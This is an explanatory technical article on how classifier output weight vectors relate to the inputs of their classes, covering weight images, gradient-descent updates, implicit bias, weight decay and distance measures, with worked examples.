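# Reconstructing class inputs from the output weights of classifier networks

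## What is an output neuron's weight vector, and what can it be compared with?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a score for each of a fixed number of classes. Training uses examples labelled with their class to set the network's weights, the constants it uses to compute the scores. The last layer has one unit per class, called an output neuron, and each output neuron has its own vector of weights. This vector can be compared with any other vector of the same length, so one can ask whether the weights for the class "3" look anything like a 3 and, if not, what they do look like. To answer this, one has to know what the vector's entries refer to, which differs between kinds of network.

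### From pixels to a class score

Handwritten digits are the usual test case. The standard collection, MNIST, contains 70,000 of them, gathered and processed by Yann LeCun and collaborators (*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, 2018). Each digit is a grey-scale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, treats as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The input vector x lists these numbers row by row. Each pixel always has the same position in x, so the picture can be recovered from the vector. For example, the pixel in row 5, column 12 is always entry 124. The label is a one-hot vector of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 everywhere else.

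There may be hidden layers between the input and output. A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common choice today is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The nonlinear function makes depth useful. Without it, two consecutive layers would together compute a linear map, which a single layer could also compute.

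The numbers that come out of the last hidden layer are the features, written h. The output neuron of class k computes from them

z_k = w_k·h + b_k,

where w_k is its weight vector, b_k its bias, and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The score z_k is the logit of class k. Logits can be any size and either sign, so a final function, softmax, turns the ten of them into probabilities:

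p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9)).

All ten values are positive and they sum to 1. Classifiers are nearly always trained with the cross-entropy loss, which for one-hot labels is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the weights, and each change to w_k is a combination of the vectors that the output neuron received.

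### A network with no hidden layer

In the simplest classifier, the pixels go straight to the output neurons, so the features are the raw input, h = x. The network consists of ten weight vectors of 784 entries each and ten biases, 7,850 numbers in all. Textbooks call this softmax regression. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses it on small pictures of clothing before introducing hidden layers, and warns that linearity is a strong assumption.

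Entry 124 of w_k multiplies only the pixel in row 5, column 12. The weight vector can therefore be reshaped into a 28 × 28 picture, called a weight image, just as a digit's pixel vector can. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, show the weight images for all ten outputs of a 784 × 10 layer, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* does the same for its own softmax regression. One can compare a weight image with a single digit or with the class mean μ_k, the average of all training pictures of that digit, which looks like a blurred digit.

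A positive entry in a weight image means that a stroke through that pixel raises the score of class k, a negative entry means that it lowers the score, and a zero entry means that it makes no difference. Unlike the pixels of a digit image, these entries can be negative, so a weight image needs a colour scale with zero somewhere in the middle. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so a background pixel has the value 0 and contributes nothing to any logit, whatever the weight at that pixel.

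The logit does not measure how closely an input resembles w_k. Suppose a picture had only two pixels and the input were (1, 0). A weight vector of (1, 0) equals the input and gives a score of 1, while a weight vector of (10, −10) is about 13.5 units away from the input and gives a score of 10. Larger weights where the input is positive raise the dot product, even if they move w_k farther from the input. Baek and colleagues contrast this with a layer they designed, which computes each class's score from the distance between w_k and the input. In an ordinary classifier, any resemblance between weights and class must arise some other way.

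The classifier's predictions also determine how w_3 differs from w_8, but not w_3 itself. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which Hanada uses to avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. Adding the same vector v to all ten weight vectors likewise changes every logit by the same amount, v·x, and leaves every probability unchanged. If v were a picture of a shoe, each of the ten weight images would contain a shoe, and the classifier would still give exactly the same answers. In a trained network, the component that all ten weight vectors share depends on the starting weights and on any penalty for large weights, so a comparison of one weight vector with its class always partly reflects that shared component.

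### What changes with hidden layers

Hanada builds a digit classifier with two hidden layers of four neurons each. Of its 3,192 weights, 40 belong to the output neurons, four for each class, which is too few to form a picture of a digit. If the last hidden layer had 784 neurons, w_k could be reshaped into a 28 × 28 square, but the square would be meaningless as an image because entry 124 would refer to hidden neuron 124 rather than to a pixel. The order of the hidden neurons is also arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the square but not the function the network computes.

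In a deep network, the weights that apply directly to pixels are in the first layer, at the opposite end from the output neurons. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, point out that researchers often show first-layer weights as pictures because these weights connect to the image's colour channels. To interpret weights deeper in the network, one must first find out what the neurons they connect represent. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, similarly hold that looking at weights can make sense in a linear model but tells little about most networks, and that it can mislead in hidden layers because of the nonlinear steps in between. In a digit classifier, the first-layer pictures also belong to hidden neurons that all ten classes share, so none of them is the picture of a class.

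That leaves two ways to compare w_k with the inputs of its class. The first is to run every training picture of a 3, for example, through the network and record h at the last hidden layer. These feature vectors have as many entries as w_3, in the same order, and their average is a class mean in feature space. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, compare weight vectors with such feature vectors using the cosine of the angle between them. *Boosting Network Weight Separability via Feed-Backward Reconstruction* (2019) plots the mean features of a class and the weights of its output neuron, neuron by neuron, as two sets of bars on one axis, and reports both a Euclidean distance and a cosine. Features that have passed through ReLU are never negative, but weights often are, so a w_k with negative entries cannot equal any feature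 vector or any average of them. Subtracting the global mean, the average over all classes, gives the features both signs and removes that particular obstacle.

This comparison is more precise, but it relates the weights to the class only as the earlier layers have transformed it. A close match in feature space does not show what either vector would look like as an image. The alternative is to map w_k back to pixels with another method, such as multiplying the weights of successive layers together or searching for an input that produces a high logit. The image then depends on the method as well as the weights.

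Output weight vectors can also be compared with each other. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) trains digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and computes the cosine between every pair of output weight vectors. The 10 × 10 table of cosines does not depend on the order or number of the hidden neurons, so it can be compared between separately trained networks. Comparing w_3 in one network with w_3 in another entry by entry would make no sense.

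### What one entry refers to

For digits, with layer sizes chosen only for illustration, the possibilities are as follows.

| Network | Entries in w_k | One entry refers to |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 784 | one pixel |
| Fully connected, last hidden layer of 50 neurons | 50 | one hidden neuron |
| Convolutional, 64 maps of 7 × 7, flattened | 3,136 | one channel at one position |
| Convolutional, 64 maps of 7 × 7, global average pooling | 64 | one channel, wherever it is active |

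In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all the numbers from the previous layer, so each of the 50 hidden neurons in the second row can depend on the whole image. Each entry of w_k is how much one hidden neuron's output counts for or against class k. It doesn't show where in the image the evidence came from.

A convolutional network keeps information about position for longer. Its layers slide small grids of weights across the image and compute one number at each place. The numbers from one grid form a feature map, or channel, with large values wherever the grid detects its pattern. After several layers there are many maps, each coarser than the image (7 × 7 in this example). The network still has to turn these maps into a single vector for the output neurons.

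Flattening does so by writing out all the maps one after another. *Reducing Model Complexity for DNN Based Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2017) describes it as the common way to connect the two kinds of layer and objects to the very large number of weights it creates. For the purpose of comparison, the size has an advantage. Let A_m(u, v) be the value of channel m at row u and column v. The logit is then

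z_k = Σ w_k(m, u, v) A_m(u, v) + b_k,

with the sum running over all channels and positions. One can cut w_k into 64 small pictures of 7 × 7, one per channel, and each shows roughly where that channel's pattern speaks for a 3 and where it speaks against one. It is a map of places, though a coarse one, and it is in terms of patterns rather than brightness. This holds only if the flattened maps go directly to the output neurons. In the conventional design that *Network In Network* (2013) describes, further fully connected layers follow the flattening, and then the entries of w_k refer to hidden neurons, as in the second row of the table.

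Global average pooling replaces each map with its average, h_m, which leaves one number per channel. The logit becomes

z_k = Σ w_k(m) h_m + b_k,

now summed over channels only. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the class score in this form, leaving out the bias. Pooling is equivalent to flattening with a restriction: all 49 weights that belong to one channel must be equal, each of them w_k(m)/49. A pattern in the top left corner therefore adds exactly as much to the score as the same pattern at the bottom right. A 6 has its loop at the bottom and a 9 has it at the top, and output weights after pooling have no means of expressing that difference. If the network tells the two apart, the distinction must already lie in the channels. Zhou and colleagues do recover positions by weighting the maps before averaging them, but the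 map they obtain belongs to one particular input, not to the class.

Pooled features are now common. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses them as the feature vector for convolutional networks in general. It calls the layer they come from the penultimate layer and the output layer after it the classification head, which are the usual names in this literature. In ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, the feature vector has 512 entries, so the output weights for C classes form a C × 512 matrix (*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, 2026). The original version of the idea, in *Network In Network*, used one feature map for each class and fed the averages directly into softmax. A network of that kind has no output weights, so there is no w_k to compare.

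### Three uses of the word "reconstruction"

A class reconstruction is an image, derived from a trained network, that stands for the inputs of one class. The simplest candidate is the weight image of a network without hidden layers. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) obtains another by running the network in reverse from a one-hot output for the desired class. Such an image can't be checked against a single original, since many different pictures are good examples of, say, the digit 3. The paper therefore measures the distance to the nearest training picture of the same class, so that a plausible 3 does not count as a failure just because it is new.

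Other researchers use "reconstruction" to mean recovering individual training examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) tries to recover the samples a classifier was trained on, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) shows its recovered images beside the training images they match. In this work, an exact copy of one badly written 3 would be a success even though it represents the class poorly, while a clean, average 3 would be a failure because it isn't a training example. The two uses are sometimes mixed. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) lists activation maximisation, a search from random noise for an input that makes one class's output as large as possible, among the methods for recovering training data. Because that search is guided only by the class score, its result is better thought of as a candidate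 for the class.

The word "reconstruction" has an older use in connection with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short vector and then rebuilds the input from it. The rebuilt version is the reconstruction, and training reduces the difference between it and the original input. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) builds an autoencoder into a digit classifier, which compares each encoded digit with 15 stored vectors and can decode those vectors into pictures. These pictures come from a decoder trained to produce images, though they may look like class reconstructions. An ordinary classifier has no decoder, and its cross-entropy loss depends only on the logits, regardless of whether w_k resembles a digit.

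## How does training put inputs into an output neuron's weights?

Training adds a multiple of each input to an output neuron's weight vector, and the cross-entropy loss determines the size and sign of that multiple. In a network with no hidden layer, the inputs are pictures, so the trained weight image is a combination of training pictures, some added and some subtracted.

### The update for one picture

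Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by a constant called the learning rate, η.

For picture i with correct class c, the loss is −log p_c. Inserting the softmax formula gives

L_i = −z_c + log(exp(z_0) + … + exp(z_9)).

When z_k rises, the second term rises at the rate p_ik, the probability that the network gives class k for this picture. The first term falls at the rate 1 if k is the correct class and otherwise stays the same. Let y_ik be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, as in the one-hot label. The slope of the loss with respect to z_k is then p_ik − y_ik. Since z_k = w_k·x_i + b_k, the chain rule gives

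∂L_i/∂w_k = (p_ik − y_ik) x_i,

and one step changes w_k by η(y_ik − p_ik) x_i. Adding up all the steps gives

w_k = w_k(start) + η Σ (y_ik − p_ik) x_i,

where the sum runs over every use of every picture, with the probability the network gave at that moment.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a 3 a probability of 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for the other eight digits together. The step adds 0.4η times the picture to w_3, subtracts 0.3η times the picture from w_8, and subtracts a total of 0.1η times the picture from the other eight vectors. If the network had given "3" a probability of 0.999, the step would have added only 0.001η times the picture to w_3. Pictures that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore change the weights very little, while a 3 that it confidently classifies as an 8 is added to w_3 and subtracted from w_8 with a factor close to η.

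MNIST pixels are never negative, so pictures of a 3 can only raise the entries of w_3, and pictures of other digits can only lower them. If w_3 started at zero, any negative entry in its weight image comes from other digits with ink at that pixel.

The coefficients y_ik − p_ik for one picture add up to zero across the ten classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the ten weight vectors. The component that all ten share, their average, therefore stays at its starting value.

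Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient Descent*, derives the same kind of sum for a single neuron and splits it into a part that raises the neuron's response and a part that lowers it. Wang then drops the starting weights, arguing that they become negligible next to the sum. That is reasonable for most pixels, but not for those that are black in every training picture, such as the corners of MNIST digits. For these pixels, the update multiplies the coefficient by zero, so the weight keeps its starting value. Wang also identifies this effect as a source of leftover weights on uninformative inputs. In a weight image, these appear as random speckle around the edge.

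### The first step from zero

If all weights and biases start at zero, all logits are zero and each of the K classes has probability 1/K. Suppose that the classes have equally many pictures and that the step uses the average gradient over the whole training set. Pictures of class k then have the coefficient 1 − 1/K and all others have −1/K. The result is

w_k = (η/K)(μ_k − μ),

where μ_k is the class mean and μ the global mean. For the digit 3, this is the average 3 minus the average digit. It is positive where 3s have more ink than digits in general and negative where they have less. Ink that all digits have in common cancels out.

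When class sizes are unequal, the step is η((N_k/N)μ_k − μ/K) instead, where class k has N_k of the N pictures. For a rare class, the step adds less of the class's own mean but still subtracts μ/K, so the weight vector begins mostly as a negative of the average picture.

An example with three pixels and one picture per class shows the cancellation. Class A is the picture (1, 1, 0) and class B is (1, 0, 1). Both weight vectors start at zero, there are no biases, and one step sums the gradients of both pictures with a learning rate of 2. Both probabilities are ½, so

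w_A = 2 × [½ (1, 1, 0) − ½ (1, 0, 1)] = (0, 1, −1),

w_B = 2 × [½ (1, 0, 1) − ½ (1, 1, 0)] = (0, −1, 1).

The first pixel is bright in every picture of class A, yet its weight in w_A is zero because it is just as bright in class B. The third pixel is black in class A and gets a weight of −1. The classifier already classifies both pictures correctly. Picture A has a logit of 1 for class A and −1 for class B, which gives class A a probability of 0.88.

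More steps make w_A longer without changing its direction. The coefficient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so the second step gives (0, 1.24, −1.24). The third gives (0, 1.39, −1.39). The direction stays the same because each class has only one picture and the two pictures always have coefficients of the same size. In real data, the pictures in a class differ and the network fits some sooner than others, so their coefficients become unequal and the weight vector changes direction.

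### From class means to covariances

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, calculated how the weight vector changes direction for a single neuron that separates two classes. Their loss was the squared difference between output and label rather than cross-entropy, and they drew a new example at every step. In each input, two numbers were the coordinates of a point drawn from one of two rectangles, one for each class, and the rest were noise.

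They expanded the average update in powers of the neuron's weighted sum. At the lowest order, the weights point along the difference between the two class means, μ₊ − μ₋, just as in the first step above. With the next order included, they settle at

w ∝ S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where S is the within-class covariance matrix. It records how much each input varies around its class mean and which inputs vary together. This solution is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups.

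Multiplying by S⁻¹ can change a weight image considerably, even producing a dark patch where the class means are identical. Take two pixels that each have a variance of 1 within a class and a covariance of 0.5. The first is brighter by 1 in the positive class, and the second has the same average in both. The difference of means is (1, 0), but S⁻¹(1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.5), so the second pixel gets a negative weight. Because the two pixels vary together within a class, subtracting half the second from the first removes some of the first pixel's random variation. This lowers the within-class variance of the score from 1 to 0.75 and keeps the class averages 1 apart.

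Higher orders add statistics beyond means and covariances. In the simulation, the weight vector was closest to the difference of means early in training, then moved towards the linear discriminant, and finally towards the line that separates the rectangles without error. Softmax is also nearly linear while the logits are small, so cross-entropy training from small weights should begin the same way.

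The calculation does not carry over to deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested those by experiment. They made several artificial copies of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 separately on the real photographs and on each copy, always from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real photographs. As long as a network trained on a copy does as well as the one trained on real photographs, the latter has presumably not yet used anything that the copy lacks.

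| Artificial training images | What they preserve of each class | Steps with the same test accuracy as real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from one Gaussian distribution per class | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Mean, covariance and some finer structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by another classifier | More of the finer structure | About 2,000 |

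Each step used 128 photographs, so the Gaussian copy was sufficient for the first 6,400 photographs. The order was the same in a fully connected network with one hidden layer, three kinds of convolutional network, a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on another image collection. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, the Gaussian copy again matched at first for the two smallest networks, but for the deeper ones the accuracies differed almost immediately. All these experiments measured accuracy, so for deep networks they show which image properties the whole network uses, not how w_k changes direction.

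Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by training on real images and testing on altered ones. One alteration changed the images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another. A network that relied on these statistics should assign the altered images to the other class. After 1,024 training steps, one family of convolutional networks did so for over 40% of them, compared with 10% expected by chance. The effect had largely disappeared by the end of training. Networks trained on MNIST, however, lost little of their sensitivity to means and covariances, probably because these two statistics are enough to generate recognisable digits. This makes digits an unusually favourable case for finding class averages in a classifier.

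The order also appears outside classification. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that for about the first 1,000 training steps, a network trained to remove noise from CIFAR10 pictures does equally well on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. The cause is less certain. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these happen to be the patterns that means and covariances capture.

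### Why the weights keep growing

In the three-pixel example, w_A got longer at every step, even though the classifier made no mistakes after the first step. The same happens whenever the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weight vectors gives every training picture its highest logit for the correct class. Multiplying such weights by ten also multiplies the correct logit's lead over the others by ten, which lowers the loss. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so longer weights can always lower it further. Separability is common when there are many pixels and few pictures, because any set of linearly independent pictures is separable, whatever their labels.

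Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the length, or norm, of the weights then grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. The growth slows itself down: if the correct logit leads by m, the picture's coefficient is roughly e^(−m), so longer weights mean smaller updates. For softmax classifiers they showed that, for almost all separable datasets,

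w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + a remainder that stays bounded,

where ŵ_k is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest set of weights that gives every correct logit a lead of at least 1. In the three-pixel example ŵ_A is (0, ½, −½). The second entry of w_A is about 4.1 after a thousand steps and about 7.6 after a million, and by then the vector is far longer than the picture it belongs to.

The exponential also determines which pictures dominate the late updates. If the correct logit leads by 5 more for one picture than for another, the first contributes about 150 times less to the update. Average members of the class therefore influence w_k mainly early in training, and later updates come almost entirely from borderline pictures, those closest to being mistaken for another class.

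In principle this could keep turning the weight image for a very long time, because the direction's distance from its limit shrinks only as 1/log t. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that most of the turning happens early. In simulations with two small datasets, the direction quickly came near its limit while the norm kept growing slowly. The proof covers only rough alignment, so it doesn't rule out a long, slow correction at the end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as mostly growth with a little rotation. During this phase, a weight image whose colour scale adapts to its largest entry would hardly change, but any measurement that depends on the length of w_k would.

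Soudry and colleagues also followed a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set.

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

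The weight norm doubled and was still rising after the training error reached zero. On the validation pictures, which the network did not train on, the error fell while the loss more than doubled. Larger weights make all predictions more confident, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Weight decay, early stopping and Adam

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w_k‖² to the loss for each weight vector. Each step then multiplies w_k by 1 − ηλ before adding the usual combination of inputs. Older contributions fade, including the starting weights and the speckle on pixels that are always black, but this can be very slow. With η = 0.005 and λ = 0.0005, the values Refinetti and colleagues used for their fully connected network, a starting weight that receives no other updates would take about 277,000 steps to shrink by half at a constant learning rate.

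The penalty also stops the growth. In the three-pixel example with λ = 0.01, the entries of w_A settle at about 1.96 and −1.96. More generally, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that at any point where the penalised loss has zero slope,

w_k = (1/(λn)) Σ (y_ik − p_ik) x_i,

where the sum now includes each of the n training pictures exactly once, with its final probability. The starting weights and the history of training have dropped out. No picture can reach a probability of exactly 1 here, because w_k consists entirely of what the classifier still gets slightly wrong.

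Early stopping ends training before the norm becomes large. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares it, starting from zero weights, with a penalty on the squared norm. For each stopping time, some penalty strength gives weights whose norm differs by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose direction differs by at most 45 degrees. This guarantee is loose for comparing weight images, since two vectors 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.71. Wu and colleagues also proved that with noisy labels and more weights than examples, a well-chosen stopping time gives accurate probabilities, whereas the loss on new data grows without bound if training continues forever. The ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

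The explanation so far assumes that each update is a multiple of the gradient. Momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, still produces a sum of inputs. Adam, a widely used method, does not, because it divides each entry of the averaged gradient by that entry's recent size. If Adam starts from zero weights and uses the whole training set, its first step raises the weight of every pixel where the class mean exceeds the global mean and lowers it where the class mean falls short, by the same amount however large the difference is. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that on separable data Adam also ends up with a different solution from gradient descent, one that limits the largest single weight rather than the overall length of the weight vector. Two classifiers trained on the same data can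 therefore have different weight images if they were trained with different optimisers.

### The same sum with moving features

In a deep network the output neurons receive features instead of pixels, and the derivation holds with h_i in place of x_i:

w_k = w_k(start) + η Σ (y_ik − p_ik) h_i.

When the output weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step is again proportional to the class mean minus the global mean, but both means are now in feature space. ReLU features are never negative, so here too examples of class k can only raise the entries of w_k, and other examples can only lower them.

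But the earlier layers are training at the same time, so h_i changes. A photograph used at step 10 and again at step 10,000 contributes two different vectors, and the first may be unlike anything the network would produce at the end of training. Under weight decay these early contributions fade, and the formula of Yeh and colleagues holds exactly with the final features. They checked it on a VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR10. After they briefly optimised the last layer further, to reach a point where the loss had zero slope, the weighted sum of training features reproduced the network's output probabilities with a correlation of almost 1. The subtracted examples can help explain a network's mistakes. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, the examples that counted most against "antelope" included many pictures that showed antelopes with another animal but were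 labelled as the other animal.

How the features change during training depends on the hidden neurons. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) wrote the update for a hidden neuron's weights as a sum of inputs, each multiplied by two extra factors, the neuron's output weight and the slope of its nonlinear function at that input. If all output weights start at zero, the first training step leaves the hidden layers unchanged. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it.

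In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer trained on four clusters of random inputs, two per class, while their output weights stayed fixed. Many ReLU neurons specialised in the single cluster they happened to favour at the start. Neurons with the S-shaped tanh function, whose slope is largest near zero, came to respond to the difference between the classes. The ReLU features therefore retained more of the structure of the inputs, while the tanh features mainly reflected the labels. An output weight vector built from ReLU features can carry more information about the original inputs, even though both networks add and subtract features by the same rule.

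## How is the distance between a weight vector and the inputs of its class measured?

The average distance from the weight vector w_k to the inputs of a class c is

D(k, c) = (1/N_c) Σ ‖x_i − w_k‖,

where the sum runs over the N_c inputs of class c. The Euclidean distance ‖x_i − w_k‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors' entries. A digit classifier has ten weight vectors and ten classes, which gives a 10 × 10 table of distances. The diagonal holds the distance from each weight vector to its own class. In a deep network the features h_i take the place of x_i.

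### The class mean sets the floor

Squared distances are easier to analyse because their average splits into two parts. Write x_i − w_k as (x_i − μ_k) + (μ_k − w_k), square it, and average over class k. The cross term contains the average of x_i − μ_k, which is zero, so

mean squared distance = ‖w_k − μ_k‖² + S_k,

where S_k is the within-class scatter, the average squared distance of the inputs from their class mean. No vector can get below S_k, and only the class mean reaches it. Any closeness between w_k and its class is therefore closeness to one blurred picture. A real 3 from the training set does worse than the blur: its mean squared distance to the 3s is, on average over all such pictures, 2S_k.

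The nearest-picture distance in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* does not favor blur in this way, because an exact copy of any training picture scores zero. The paper averages this distance over 1,000 reconstructions from each of 30 networks, but only for artificial two-dimensional data. On MNIST, the reconstructions were unstable or poor, and the paper reports no distances for them.

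### Baselines

MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308. The average squared length of a digit is therefore 784 × (0.131² + 0.308²), or about 88, so an all-black image lies about 9.4 from a typical digit. A weight vector at a distance of 9.4 from its class is no closer to it than a vector of zeros. The table lists the distances that other vectors would have in place of w_k.

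| Vector | Mean squared distance to class k |
|---|---|
| Class mean | S_k |
| A random picture of the class | 2S_k on average |
| Global mean μ | ‖μ − μ_k‖² + S_k |
| Zero vector | ‖μ_k‖² + S_k |
| Untrained random weights, n entries of variance σ² | ‖μ_k‖² + nσ² + S_k on average |
| Weight vector of another class j | ‖w_j − μ_k‖² + S_k |

Untrained weights are hard to distinguish from zeros by this measure. If they start out evenly spread between −1/28 and 1/28, a common choice for 784 inputs, nσ² is only ⅓, next to a total of about 88. A trained weight vector beats the zero vector only if

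‖w_k‖ < 2‖μ_k‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w_k and μ_k. Even a weight vector that points exactly at its class mean is farther from the class than a black picture is, once it is more than twice as long as the mean.

S_c is the same for all ten weight vectors but differs between classes, so a class whose members vary little will seem close to every weight vector. It is therefore safer to compare all ten weight vectors against one class than one weight vector against all ten classes. Even then, a small value on the diagonal may show only that the classifier works. If w_k and w_j are equally long, w_k is closer to class k than w_j is exactly when w_k·μ_k > w_j·μ_k. Apart from the biases, this is also the condition for the classifier to score class k above class j when its input is the mean of class k.

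### Scale and offset

In the three-pixel example, class A consists of the picture (1, 1, 0) and class B of (1, 0, 1), and one training step gave w_A = (0, 1, −1) and w_B = (0, −1, 1). With a single picture per class, the scatter and the floor are both zero. The difference between picture A and w_A is (1, 0, 1), so w_A lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from its own class, the same distance as the zero vector. The distance from w_A to class B is √6 ≈ 2.45.

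Multiplying both weight vectors by 10 multiplies both logits by 10, so every decision stays the same. The distance from w_A rises to √182 ≈ 13.5 for its own class and √222 ≈ 14.9 for class B. Ordinary training has a similar effect. After a million steps, w_A is about (0, 7.6, −7.6), which is 10.1 from picture A.

Adding the same vector to both weight vectors also leaves every decision unchanged. Adding (10, 0, 0) changes w_A to (10, 1, −1), which lies 9.1 from its class. Adding (1, ½, ½) instead gives a distance of 0.71. The raw distance therefore depends on the overall scale of the weights and the component the two vectors share, neither of which affects classification.

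### Fitting one scale and one offset

Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati (2020), in *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks*, remove both ambiguities by choosing the scale and offset that bring the weights closest to the data. They replace each weight vector by a centre

c_k = αw_k + u,

with one positive number α and one vector u for all classes. Using the same α and u everywhere is what keeps the classifier's decisions intact, provided that the biases are also multiplied by α. A separate α for each class would bring the centres closer still, but it would change which class wins.

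The quantity to minimise is the sum of ‖x − c_q(x)‖² over all training pictures, where q(x) is the output neuron with the highest logit for x. A 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 thus counts towards the centre of the 8s. To measure distances to the labelled classes, one would use the label instead. Setting the slopes with respect to α and u to zero gives

α = Σ w_q(x)·(x − u) / Σ ‖w_q(x)‖²,

u = the average of x − αw_q(x) over all pictures.

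Each equation contains the other unknown, so the method starts with α = 0 and alternates between them. In the example, α = 0 makes u the average of the two pictures, (1, ½, ½). For picture A, x − u is then (0, ½, −½), whose dot product with w_A is 1. Picture B also contributes 1, and the squared lengths of the two weight vectors add up to 4, so α = 2/4 = ½. Putting this back into the second equation returns the same u, and the procedure has converged. The centres are

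c_A = ½(0, 1, −1) + (1, ½, ½) = (1, 1, 0),

c_B = ½(0, −1, 1) + (1, ½, ½) = (1, 0, 1),

which are the two pictures exactly. Had the weights been ten times as long, α would have been 0.05 and the centres the same. Had they contained a common vector, u would have cancelled it.

The fit is an ordinary linear regression with slope α and intercept u. The intercept alone has 784 adjustable numbers on MNIST, so the fit can look good even when the weights contribute little. With α = 0, every centre is the average digit, which is already much closer to the data than a black picture. The weights' contribution is therefore only the improvement over this global mean. In the example, the weights remove all the remaining error, because the two pictures differ along a single direction and the weights point along it. Ten classes of real digits differ in up to nine directions, and the weight vectors have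 to match all of them with one shared scale.

### Why a distance classifier needs different biases

The centres suggest another way to classify, by assigning each input to the nearest one. Expanding the squared distance shows how this relates to the usual scores:

‖x − c_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c_k·x + ‖c_k‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of c_k·x − ½‖c_k‖². This is a logit with weight vector c_k and bias −½‖c_k‖², so every distance classifier is also an inner-product classifier. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, use the same expansion to write a layer of distances as a fully connected layer. They point out that training can set the bias freely in a fully connected layer, while the centres and the input determine it in a distance layer.

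Going the other way takes an extra term, because a trained bias will rarely equal −½‖c_k‖². Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues add a constant d_k² to each squared distance. One can think of it as an extra pixel that is 0 in every picture and d_k in the centre, so that the centre sits a little outside the space of pictures. The two classifiers make identical decisions if

d_k² = 2γ − 2αb_k − ‖c_k‖²,

where γ is any number large enough to keep all the right-hand sides from being negative.

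A one-pixel case shows what these constants do. Suppose the centres are 1 for class A and 3 for class B, and the trained classifier switches from A to B at 2.5. Without the constants, the nearest-centre rule always switches halfway between the centres, here at 2, so it would assign an input of 2.2 to B although the classifier assigns it to A. Setting d_A² = 0 and d_B² = 2 moves the switch back to 2.5.

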